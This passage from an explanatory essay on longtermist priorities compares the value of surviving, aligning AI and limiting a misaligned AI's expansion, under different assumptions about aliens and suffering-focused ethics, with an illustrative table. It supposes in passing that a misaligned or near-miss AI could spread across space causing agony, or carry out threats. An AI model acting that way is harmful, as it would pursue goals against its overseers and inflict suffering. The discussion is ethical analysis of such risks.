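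Much of the work wouldn't change, because a more careful transition to advanced AI both makes extinction less likely and improves the future if humanity survives. The ranking matters more for projects that do only one of these, such as tracking asteroids or working out how to treat digital minds.

An astrobiologist who commented on Riché's series thought that guesses about aliens are far too speculative to base millions of dollars of spending on. Another commenter replied that being unsure about aliens doesn't justify counting their contribution as zero, and that we may be unable to tell whether preventing extinction makes the far future better. This uncertainty affects the case for alignment less, because alignment has a value of 1 in every version of the model.

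### A different order for those focused on suffering

Even that result depends on an aligned human civilization being better than a misaligned AI. On a strict suffering-focused view, both may do harm and an empty galaxy is best, so the value of each aim has to be reassessed.

In the earlier illustrative cases, a misaligned AI caused 0.01 units of suffering, caring aliens who settled their share of the space caused 0.0016, and cruel aliens caused 0.64. Suppose an aligned human civilization causes 0.0025, the same as caring aliens would if they had all the space. With a 50% chance of alignment, an expansion from Earth then causes 0.005 on average. The table shows how much suffering each aim prevents per unit of probability. A negative number means the aim adds suffering.

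| Aim | If the aliens are caring | If the aliens are cruel |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving to expand | −0.0034 | 0.635 |
| Making expansion aligned | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| Both together | 0.0021 | 0.32 |
| Making a misaligned AI less likely to expand | 0.0084 | −0.63 |

If the aliens are caring, limiting a failed AI is slightly better than alignment, because it leaves part of the space empty. If they are cruel, limiting a failed AI is the worst of the four options and surviving is the best, even though what survives may be a misaligned AI. Alignment helps a little in both cases, but a small risk of a near miss could make it harmful overall. If one in 100,000 apparently aligned futures were a near miss that spent all its energy on causing agony, that would add 0.01 units on average, more than alignment prevents.

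Many people hold a less strict view, that adding happy people doesn't make the world better but adding miserable people makes it worse. *The asymmetry and the far future* argues that, given some plausible further premises, this view has much the same practical implications as caring only about suffering. The view makes it very important to influence how the long-run future goes, but much less important to ensure that there is one. The essay counts this against the view.

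Someone unsure whether expansion would do more harm than good might still want humanity to survive, so that wiser people could decide later. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this benefit is small, because in most of the worst futures indifferent or malicious agents are in charge, and they would make worse decisions than we would. DiGiovanni, their critic, recommends working directly on preventing the worst kinds of suffering. That could include ensuring that a small error can't reverse an AI's goals, or that an AI has no reason to carry out threats. Neither requires knowing whether the aliens are kind.
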